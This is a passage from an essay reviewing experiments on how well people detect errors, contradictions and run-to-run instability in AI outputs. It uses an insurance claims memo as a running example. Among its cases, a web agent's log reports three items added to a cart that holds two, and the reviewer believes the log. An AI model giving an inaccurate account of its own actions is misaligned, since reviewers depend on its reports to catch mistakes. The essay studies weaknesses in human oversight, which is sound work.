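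Most remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. Only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. In that one, searchers were given bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, in among the rare ones. The office equivalent would be a short run of memos with many planted errors, after which someone tells the reviewer which errors she missed.

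Rare faults could be even harder to find in text than in pictures. A searcher knows what a tool looks like, but a false sentence can look just like a true one, so a reviewer often doesn't know what to look for. However, people normally read sentences in order instead of hunting around as they would in a picture, so a reviewer who reads the whole memo should skip less of it.

### Contradictions on the page

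A contradiction within one memo should be the easiest kind of instability to notice. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested whether 94 psychology students noticed contradictions in short texts about the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. Each student read three texts, and in two of them the last sentence contradicted the one before it. The experimenters told the students to look for contradictions, pointed out examples in a practice text and let them take as long as they liked. After each text, the students rated their understanding of it from 1 to 4.

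The team varied the length of the text and the phrasing of the contradiction. In the political text, one sentence described erratic changes in voters' opinions. In one version, the next sentence offered an explanation for "this stability", as if the text had already established it. In the other, the stability came at the end of the sentence as a new conclusion. Each version had 47 readers at each length:

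| Length and phrasing | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, as established | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph, as new | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs, as established | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs, as new | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

The paper's discussion gives 51% as the highest share of contradictions that students failed to detect, but that figure leaves out students who missed a contradiction and said they understood the text poorly. Including them raises it to 62%. In texts with no contradiction, 15% of students who read one paragraph and 19% of those who read three wrongly marked one of the last two sentences as contradictory. Combining the miss and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 2.3 in the easiest condition and 0.6 in the hardest.

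Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of phrasing to how readers treat known and new information. When a sentence refers to something as already known, readers look for it in what they have read and find the mismatch, but they add new information to what they know without looking back. Suppose a memo states that a pipe burst without warning. A handler will probably stop if the next sentence begins "This slow leak", but may accept "Corrosion thinned the wall over several years, producing a slow leak" as further detail.

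The team also suggests that readers assume they are following a text until something trips them up, which would explain how a student could miss a contradiction and still feel confident. This false confidence doesn't seem to have been due to careless students. The numbers who showed it on neither, one or both texts were close to what chance would produce if everyone who read the same length of text were equally prone to it. This is a weak test because each student read only two contradictory texts, but it doesn't support the idea that an office could solve the problem by choosing careful people.

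Unlike most reviewers, these students were on the alert. In two earlier unpublished studies by the same team, students read a 1,600-word text on visual perception without being told to look for contradictions. A late passage contradicted something the text had implied but never stated. The share of readers who were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage was 92% in the first study and 95% in the second. In interviews, nobody in the second group reported noticing anything wrong. Contradictions of an unstated implication are harder to check for than contradictions between adjacent sentences, but AI memos can contain them too.

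Some readers resolve a contradiction without realising it. In Otero and Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), many people failed to notice contradictory statements in brief paragraphs. When they later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the contradiction away. Their model attributes this to readers trusting their overall interpretation of the text or their prior beliefs too much. A handler who decides on page one that the pipe burst suddenly might assume that slow seepage mentioned on page three refers to a different leak.

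Readers may miss contradictions even when they have the memory and reasoning ability to notice them. In Markman's *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, 12-year-olds accepted a sizeable share of essays with obvious inconsistencies, even though they could recall the information and draw the necessary inferences. An adult reviewer's knowledge of her subject should help her recognise false statements, but it may help less with judging whether she has understood a text. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had physics and music students read 16 texts from both fields. The more expertise students had in a field, the less closely their confidence matched their performance on its texts. People cited this result for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their own understanding less accurately than novices do, a claim that Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) re-examine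 in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*. Findings from students with several physics courses may not apply to a claims handler with twenty years' experience.

The effect of length may also not carry over to office work. Glenberg and colleagues point out that their students expected a true-or-false test, which may have encouraged shallow reading. A handler has to build up an overall picture before she approves a payment, and the earlier paragraphs could help her see what doesn't fit. If misses did keep rising with length, that would be worrying, because AI memos often run to more than three paragraphs.

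### Change that comes slowly

The 1992 report on constant and alternating software includes another experiment that is relevant to drift. Software took over one of the three flying tasks for ten minutes at a time, and its behaviour occasionally changed slightly. The steering target wandered slowly, or the software was late to respond to a gauge or switch off a fuel pump. Parasuraman and colleagues had asked participants to note such deviations and report them afterwards. Participants reported 50% of the deviations for steering, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel.

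Only six people experienced each kind of deviation. They were also doing two other tasks by hand at the time and had to report from memory. Still, this is one of very few experiments that measured whether people notice that a machine is behaving differently, and people who knew there would be something to notice missed at least half of it.

For the last 20 minutes of the main experiment, the software suddenly stopped catching any gauge faults. People who were used to constant reliability then caught more faults than before, so they seem to have responded to the change, but they still caught fewer than those whose software's reliability had alternated.

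Neither experiment lowered an aid's reliability gradually, as might happen with a deteriorating AI system. Studies of changing displays come somewhat closer. Becker and colleagues describe two sets of experiments in which viewers watched parts of a display slowly change colour and had to respond when one reached a target colour. In one set, viewers missed targets more often when targets were rare. The other set did not show this effect, perhaps because the target colour was visible only a small part of the time whether targets were rare or common.

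Those viewers knew which colour to watch for. A claims handler whose system starts referring one claim in twenty-five instead of one in ten has no such cue, because no single memo is wrong. To test whether she would notice, an experimenter would have to change the system in small steps over weeks, without telling her, and record when she first mentioned a change.

A reviewer's standard can also shift while she judges the system. In the search experiments, people became less willing to report targets as the targets became rarer. The reverse happened in experiments where people sorted coloured dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals. As clear cases became rarer, people began to count milder ones. The difference seems to depend partly on whether people get feedback. If the second pattern holds for memos, a reviewer whose system slowly gets worse could become more tolerant of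 small mistakes and flag about as many mistakes in June as in January.

### Several people, one case

Organisations had hidden variation in their decisions before they used AI, because their staff disagree with one another. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a noise audit at an insurance company, in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. The company's executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, so if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another might set one of $16,700. Among claims adjusters who valued the same claims, the median difference was 43%.

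The executives had been wrong about their own experienced staff by a factor of about five. One person normally handles each case, so nobody had seen two prices for the same case, just as nobody compares the two burst pipe memos.

A noise audit mostly measures differences between people. Run-to-run variation is more like one underwriter setting different prices for the same case on different days, which Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise. It is hard to measure in people because they may remember the case and repeat their answer. A language model that starts each request afresh has no memory of earlier runs, so an office can send it the same file ten times and compare the results.

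Comparing memos takes more work than comparing premiums, where anyone can calculate the difference. Two memos might recommend the same payment for incompatible reasons, one because the pipe failed suddenly and the other because the policy covers gradual wear. An audit that recorded only the payments would count the memos as agreeing, and the insurer would discover the conflict only if someone read both.

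## Experiments that show people AI outputs that disagree

If a colleague put the two burst pipe memos side by side, the handler could at least see the conflict, which isn't visible in ordinary review. Several experiments have tested what people do when shown conflicting AI outputs. They are the most direct evidence on unstable output because language models wrote the conflicting texts. But most of them measured how much people trusted the system or which answer they gave, not how many people noticed the conflict.

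### One, two or three answers to the same question

Lee, Son and colleagues (*One vs. Many*, 2024) asked 252 people online which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The team counted the United Kingdom as correct, an answer that only about a fifth of people gave in a pilot. Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three passages that the team said an AI assistant had written. They then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7.

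The conflicting passages came from real variation between runs. The researchers sent GPT-3.5 the same question repeatedly until they had one passage naming the UK and another naming Germany. They then edited the two to have the same structure and matching details, kept each under 180 words, and made reworded versions of both. Participants read passages that all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were a mixture of the two.

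People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations or so, a small drop for a system that had just given two incompatible answers to a factual question. Some participants concluded that they couldn't trust it, while others thought its reasoning still seemed sound. Some said the AI had become confused or had looked up wrong information. These participants noticed the conflict but did not understand that the same system can answer the same question differently by chance, so they might not expect it to happen again.

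The paper also reports that conflict between passages improved comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations overall. The gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider" what each passage said. The scores fit this account, since they rose on the main answer and on a detail that differed between the passages, but not on a detail that was the same in all of them.

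This second result is weaker than the first. People had similar raw comprehension scores whether their passages conflicted or agreed, and the gain appeared only after the team adjusted for other factors, such as the share of passages that were correct. That adjustment is hard to make with two passages, because a conflicting pair always contained one correct passage and an agreeing pair contained two or none. Part of the apparent benefit could therefore come from having a correct passage to compare with a wrong one. People also scored much better on the main question when all their passages were correct, which suggests that the score partly measured whether they had been given the right answer.

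The clearest finding comes from people who saw no conflict because they read either one passage or several that agreed. Of the 57 whose first answer differed from the passages, 54 switched to the AI's answer. Nineteen of the 57 had started with the right answer and read only wrong passages, and 18 of them gave it up. Some may have been reporting what the passage claimed rather than what they believed, because the question was part of a comprehension test. Even so, reading a second and third passage that repeated the same mistake did not protect people from it.

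At the end, a questionnaire asked participants whether they had noticed any inconsistencies. The paper does not report how many said yes, though it quotes several who clearly had. The share who said yes would probably overstate how often people notice conflicting outputs at work, because the team had told participants why they were getting several passages, and a question about inconsistencies may prompt people to remember one.

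### Contradictions inside one answer

A reviewer can find a contradiction within a single memo, without seeing a second output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied how such contradictions affect people's answers. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants weren't told this. Half the responses included an explanation, and half included links to sources.

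The researchers used 12 questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. For each question, they had ChatGPT write one explanation for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. When they reread the explanations, they found contradictions in 3 of the 12 for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it wrote that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

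Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and still did so 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, so contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of adding an explanation.

Kim and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had seen the contradiction, so this result doesn't show that two thirds of people missed it. Someone might notice it and still think Theta's answer was more likely to be right, or might miss it and reject the answer on a hunch. In comments at the end, nineteen participants volunteered that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. Some people therefore noticed, but the comments can't tell us what share did, because only some participants saw a contradictory explanation and nobody asked them directly.

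The team expected that most people could notice these contradictions, because the responses were short and needed no specialist knowledge. The experiment by Glenberg and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because students missed many contradictions in short texts even when told to look for them.

The lower agreement may not have come from the contradictions. Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions to questions at random, so the three questions and the nine they were compared with may have differed in other ways that affected the result. Each contradictory explanation also contained facts that pointed to the right answer. A reader who worked out that 213 million is about half of 430 million could answer correctly without noticing that the explanation's first sentence said otherwise. A memo that gives two dates for a leak is harder to resolve, because the dates alone don't show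 which is right.

Checking for contradictions would also have limited use, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained none. Even a reader who spotted every contradiction would have caught only a quarter of the wrong answers in this set. The share could differ in ordinary use, partly because the team had asked ChatGPT to explain why each wrong answer was correct. But a model can generate a consistent explanation for a false conclusion, and in this experiment those explanations were the most persuasive.

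Links to sources had about as large an effect. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, including links reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In their comments, 45 participants said they had overruled Theta when a source conflicted with it. A claims handler can likewise compare a memo with the plumber's report. This would help her find an error in that memo, but it wouldn't show her what the model would write on another run.

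### Whether two answers mean the same thing

Someone who compares two memos must also decide which differences matter. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to the same or closely related questions and sorted the differences into five types. In the most serious type, the main answers differed. In others, the answers matched, but one response had more details, different details or a fuller explanation of the same details. The most common type was rewording. A reviewer who treated every change in wording as a warning would raise many false alarms and might soon stop looking at the comparisons.

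Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collected such judgements on a much larger scale. Three small open models answered 100 prompts ten times each. Half the prompts were questions about a short story and half came from real conversations with chatbots. The team then asked 2,976 people to rate how similar in meaning two responses were, on a six-point scale. Each person rated five pairs, for a total of 14,880 comparisons.

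The raters agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.72 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, but they still differed even after the team dropped the highest and lowest rating for each pair. Two reviewers at the insurer might therefore compare the same pair of memos and disagree about whether the system had changed its answer.

Wu and colleagues compared the human ratings with four automatic measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on numerical representations of meaning. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Over all pairs, the correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.75. On the prompts from real conversations, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 across models and measures. When the team scored each response by its average similarity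 to the other nine, the best existing measure reached 0.80.

The paper concludes that current methods "typically do not align well" with people's perceptions. That seems harsh for a correlation of 0.80, although the team argues that language tasks need a closer match than what usually counts as a strong correlation. The lower figures on real prompts support the conclusion better. Those figures matter for an insurer that wants software to compare memos, because the insurer's files are probably more like varied real requests than questions about a story. The study's responses were also short, averaging about 53 tokens, and its models were far weaker than current commercial ones.

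The study did not test whether people notice instability, because it gave participants two responses together and told them to compare the two. Ordinary review does not include getting a second response to compare. Similarity is also a poor substitute for agreement, since a rater might reasonably call two memos very similar when they differ only on whether to pay the claim. An insurer would instead need to ask reviewers whether it could act on both memos.

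### Displays that show the variation

The most encouraging results come from a study of blind people, who use AI to describe photographs, labels and charts. They cannot check a description against the image, so some already compare descriptions from several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that makes the comparison for them. It collects nine descriptions of an image, three from each of three models, and shows them in one of several ways.

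Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested it on nine images, including a medicine bottle, a map and a photograph of a room. For each image, they had up to four minutes to point out anything in the text that might be incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They got a single description for three of the images and a list of all nine descriptions for another three. For the other three, they got a text that merged the nine descriptions, with phrases such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta", and a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

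| What participants had | Claims flagged per image | Correct flags | False alarms | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged text and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

A flag counts as correct if the flagged claim was incorrect or speculative, and the table leaves out flags for opinions and irrelevant comments. Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged text and summary as with a single description. Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the extra flags, because false alarms fell as a share of correct and false flags, from about 22% with one description to 20% with the list and 13% with the merged text.

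The factor of 4.9 still exaggerates the benefit, because the three displays did not contain the same text. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more mistakes, so participants had more to find. Calculating a catch rate would require the number of faulty claims in each display as well as the number participants flagged. It would be even more informative to know whether someone who missed a particular mistake in one description would catch it with eight others beside it.

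The study shows that people can use disagreement as a cue. Differences between descriptions prompted 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the merged text. With a single description, people had to rely on its style. More than half of their flags were for a lack of detail, and others were for hedging words. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it sounded factual and had no words like "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

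Some differences misled people. Participants tended to distrust anything that only one or two descriptions mentioned, and one flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because some descriptions had left it out. If one memo discusses the policy's exclusion for gradual wear and another never mentions it, the memos don't contradict each other. The first might be right and the second incomplete, and a reviewer who trusted only what both memos said would discard the useful part.

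The list provides better evidence of whether people notice disagreement than the merged text and summary do. Another model had written the merged text and summary, which stated what the descriptions disagreed about, so participants were mostly assessing conflicts that software had found. With the list, they had to find the conflicts themselves. They flagged nearly as many claims that way, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two displays on this measure. But 13 of the 15 participants complained that the list contained too much information, and 11 ranked the summary as their favourite display.

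The study also did not isolate run-to-run variation. The descriptions came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so participants could flag a claim because the models differed, even if each model gave the same description every time. An insurer could similarly compare two models to look for errors, but it would have to run one model repeatedly to learn whether that model is stable. Rewording a question can change the answer too. When the team asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, it replied that they didn't really match, but when asked whether they went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

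Other tools take the same approach. RELIC, an interactive system that Lee and colleagues mention, helps people investigate a model's answers by showing them several that may be inconsistent. Luminate, which Chen and colleagues describe, lays out many generated texts in an interactive graph. Chen and colleagues wrote their comparisons as text because such graphs do not work with the screen readers that blind people use. Their participants disagreed about how much detail the text should give. Five preferred to hear which model made each claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indication of support, and two liked phrases such as "well-supported".

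These displays take time to read, so an office has to decide when to use them. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate systems with accuracy from 50% to 98%. Two passages gave better comprehension than one at every level, and three gave worse comprehension except at accuracies near 98%. They recommend showing one output when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate, and suggest highlighting the differences to make comparison easier.

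The older experiments found that people miss more faults when faults are rare, which makes the advice for accurate systems questionable. A handler whose model is right 98 times in 100 may be especially likely to approve the two wrong memos, and with only one memo per file, she cannot see that a second run would produce a different recommendation. But if she had to read two memos for every file, most pairs would agree, and she might stop comparing them properly. Software that showed her only the pairs with different recommendations would save most of that reading, as long as it could detect the differences that matter.

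### When the second answer comes later

All these displays give people the conflicting texts together. But a reviewer who reads the two burst pipe memos on different days has to recognise that the second file is the same case and remember what the first memo recommended.

The preliminary study by Kim and colleagues comes somewhat closer to this situation. In June 2024, the team watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions. The participants then tried the same questions again, using follow-up prompts such as requests for sources or challenges to the previous answer. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer, either by chance or in response to what the participant had written.

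Some participants noticed when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One was trying to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, and ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. After three more rounds of questions about individual facts, the participant reached the right answer. Another participant said they trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. That participant gave a different answer from the one ChatGPT had suggested.

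These cases show that people can notice a conflict between successive replies, but not how often they do. The paper does not count the changed answers that participants missed. The conditions were also unusually favourable for noticing. The same person saw both replies in a session of about an hour, considered one question at a time, and was already examining the answers aloud for a researcher. By contrast, a handler would have dealt with dozens of other claims between the two memos.

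Several participants in the study by Chen and colleagues had trouble remembering earlier versions even over a few minutes. They said that they had to keep track of agreements and differences as they listened to the list of nine descriptions, and that they began to doubt themselves when they couldn't recall everything. Screen readers make this harder because they read a text aloud from beginning to end, so the listener can't glance back and forth. A reviewer who sees one memo today and another next week has a similar problem, but has to remember the first one for much longer.

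The earlier arithmetic assumed that a reviewer who receives both files notices a conflict half the time, and these experiments give no figure to replace that assumption. Participants saw the texts together or within one session, and often had a reason to compare them. The results are therefore a better guide to an office's best case than to what happens when a repeat file arrives during a busy week.

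Seeing the same answer again can also reassure people too much. In the think-aloud study, some participants said they were more confident in the second round because ChatGPT had given the same answer again. Of the 47 questions completed in both rounds, participants gave the same final answer to 44, while their confidence rose on 19 and fell on 8. Repetition was only one of their reasons, and some had checked sources. But two runs of an unstable model will often agree, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so a reviewer who sees a second matching memo learns little about whether the system is stable and even less about whether it is right.

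### Which answer people choose

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, many people who read three conflicting passages appear to have chosen the answer that most of the passages gave. One said they were confident the answer was Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages." When two passages were right and one was wrong, 27 of the 38 people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the majority's. When two were wrong and one was right, 11 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

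About 70% of people followed the majority, whether it was right or wrong. When all the passages agreed, 95% followed them, so the dissenting passage did make people more independent. But 11 people gave up a correct answer even though a passage they saw supported it, and the numbers are too small to show whether a right majority persuades people more than a wrong one.

Counting votes works only if the system is usually right on the file in question. Suppose each run is independent and has probability p of being wrong. With three runs, the majority is wrong with probability

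3p² − 2p³

If each memo has a 30% chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three reduces that chance to about 22%. If each has a 60% chance of being wrong, voting raises it to about 65%. A reviewer can't tell from the three memos which kind of file she has, because two memos for refusal and one for payment could come from a system that usually gets the file right or from one that usually gets it wrong.

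With two memos there is no majority to follow. Some participants in the same study chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and others chose the one that matched what they already believed. One participant saw that one of the two AI answers matched their own and took this as a sign that it could be correct. At the insurer, a handler already leaning towards refusal could find support in one of the burst pipe memos, and would then feel that she had checked her decision against the AI. The order of the passages also mattered, as people did worse on the main question when the first one they saw was wrong.

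Checking the facts worked better in the think-aloud study, though the numbers are small. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave them a wrong one. In 7 of those cases they checked its sources, and in the other 4 they used other strategies, such as asking about the same information repeatedly. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

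The questions in these experiments had answers that someone could look up, but not every conflict between AI outputs can be settled that way. A handler who checks the sources of the two burst pipe memos will find that each quotes its evidence correctly. She would still have to decide whether a pipe that corroded for years and then failed in an afternoon counts as sudden damage or gradual wear. If the insurer has no rule for that, running the model a third time would produce a majority but wouldn't give her a better reason to pay or refuse the claim.

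## Experiments that plant errors in a single AI output

In most offices, the reviewer gets one memo and has to decide whether it is right. Researchers have tested how people handle this task by planting errors in an AI output, or in work they only labelled as AI output, and recording what people did with it. The results show how well people notice errors. None of the experiments was designed to measure whether people notice instability, but a few produced some evidence about it by accident.

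### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table from a report and a single value, such as the company's emissions of a certain type in 2020, and judged whether the value was correct. The rules for deciding were at the bottom of the screen. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on the same data. Each worker saw ten tables, and the team scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

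People caught 82% of slips in the number itself, such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of errors where the value came from the table but belonged to another year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules to see. Just 21% of people correctly judged one value that was right, which they could tell only if they knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

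A single catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what kinds of errors it covers. A claims handler might reliably correct a repair bill that the model copied wrongly and still approve most memos that misapply an exclusion clause. If she resembles these participants, her manager couldn't tell her correct judgments from her mistakes by timing her. The participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

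The participants were not experts, and more than half of the scored values were wrong. Given the earlier evidence that people miss more faults when faults are rare, the same people might do worse in an office where 2% of memos are faulty. The study also had no group that extracted the values without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made on their own.

Agents are harder to review because a mistake can happen at any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and logs its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Among completed attempts, 1 of 9 went wrong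 when the task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 when it was to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 when it was to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the log showed three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The participant read the log and believed it. The log and the cart contradicted each other on the same screen, so this was one of the few cases in these experiments where someone missed a form of instability.

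The failures do not directly show how often participants noticed errors, because some saw a fault and let it pass. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Both cases would count as misses in a record of what reviewers approved.

### The effect of an AI label

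Reviewers may also treat the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise in their own subject, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair. The others saw work with one correct answer, for which 5 was too lenient and 2 was fair.

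The teachers then gave their own mark, and the team measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off. With harsh marks, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when the label named a colleague and 1.58 when it named an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for factors such as the teacher's subject, county and age, and estimates a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label seems to matter, but its effect is at most about half a mark out of ten.

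With lenient marks, teachers were off by 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when the team analysed both scenarios together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the suggested mark was lenient than when it was harsh, regardless of who they were told had made it. Some of this may be kindness rather than oversight. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life into account, so a teacher who gives 4 out of 10 for one correct answer may still have understood the checklist.

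The reason for the label's effect is also less certain than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, and suggest that harshness itself may look like competence. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying those marks.

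Megalokonomou described this gap between opinion and behaviour in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." Beck and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had surveyed some of their participants about AI and automation a week before the emissions task, and 1,230 people completed both. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

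The two findings are compatible because Goulas and colleagues compared two labels across a group of teachers who were sceptical of AI on average, while Beck and colleagues compared sceptical people with enthusiastic ones. If anything, the Greek results agree with Beck and colleagues' finding, since the label had its clearest effect on teachers who were confident with technology, along with those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or taught humanities. Some of the differences between these groups could be due to chance.

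An insurer shouldn't rush to recruit sceptics, though. The sceptical participants also rejected more values that were correct, and in this experiment that cost them little, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Suppose that scepticism raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate by 10 percentage points. Accuracy in the experiment would rise by about 1.4 points, since

(4/7 × 10) − (3/7 × 10) ≈ 1.4

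In an office where 2% of memos are faulty, the same change would lower accuracy by 9.6 points. Contrary to what the experiment suggests, the change has a drawback, though it might still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a second look at a sound memo.

### Experience in medicine

Medical studies have looked most closely at whether experienced people resist bad suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them wrong. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI annotations and once without. The table shows how often readers rated scans as completely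 unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm where there was none.

| Experience of the reader | Mammograms: accuracy with a correct suggestion | Mammograms: accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
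| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The drops in the mammogram scores are very large, but they are measured against scores with correct suggestions, not scores with no suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column, which would make the harm from wrong ones look bigger than it was. The brain scan study is more informative because it compares the same readers with and without AI, but it had only three readers at each experience level. Wrong suggestions didn't sway its three very experienced readers, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

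*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study that did include a baseline. In a simulated diagnostic task, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were at baseline. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't consistently help.

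It is unclear whether experience protects people outside medical imaging. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with experience. A radiologist who has seen thousands of arteries can see on the scan that there is no aneurysm, but a person checking a mark or a payment recommendation may have nothing so definite to look at, and even with experience could find a reason to accept either answer.

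Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's bad advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. He cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with design limitations, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The closest medical parallel to the insurer's memos is probably a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care doctors sent out faulty AI drafts.

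### Reviewers who trusted the AI too little

Other experiments found that people relied too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, though the two can overlap. Information about the patient's context did improve their performance.

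Sánchez reports a similar pattern in a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians must have passed over much useful advice or failed to prompt the model in a way that produced it.

Some reviewers do very well with AI. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez summarises, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. It was no more likely to flag healthy women. However, the trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes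 the radiologists caught.

These results are a reason not to treat every accepted suggestion as automation bias. A reviewer who overrules a good system will introduce errors, as most of the online workers did when they rejected the correct emissions figure. She may also introduce variation. If two handlers respond differently to the same sound memo, the insurer's decisions will be unstable even though the model's output is stable.

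### Changes to the task

Few of the changes researchers have tried helped people catch more errors. Beck and colleagues tested three. For one, they offered half of the participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the top 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it, or because participants were already doing their best.

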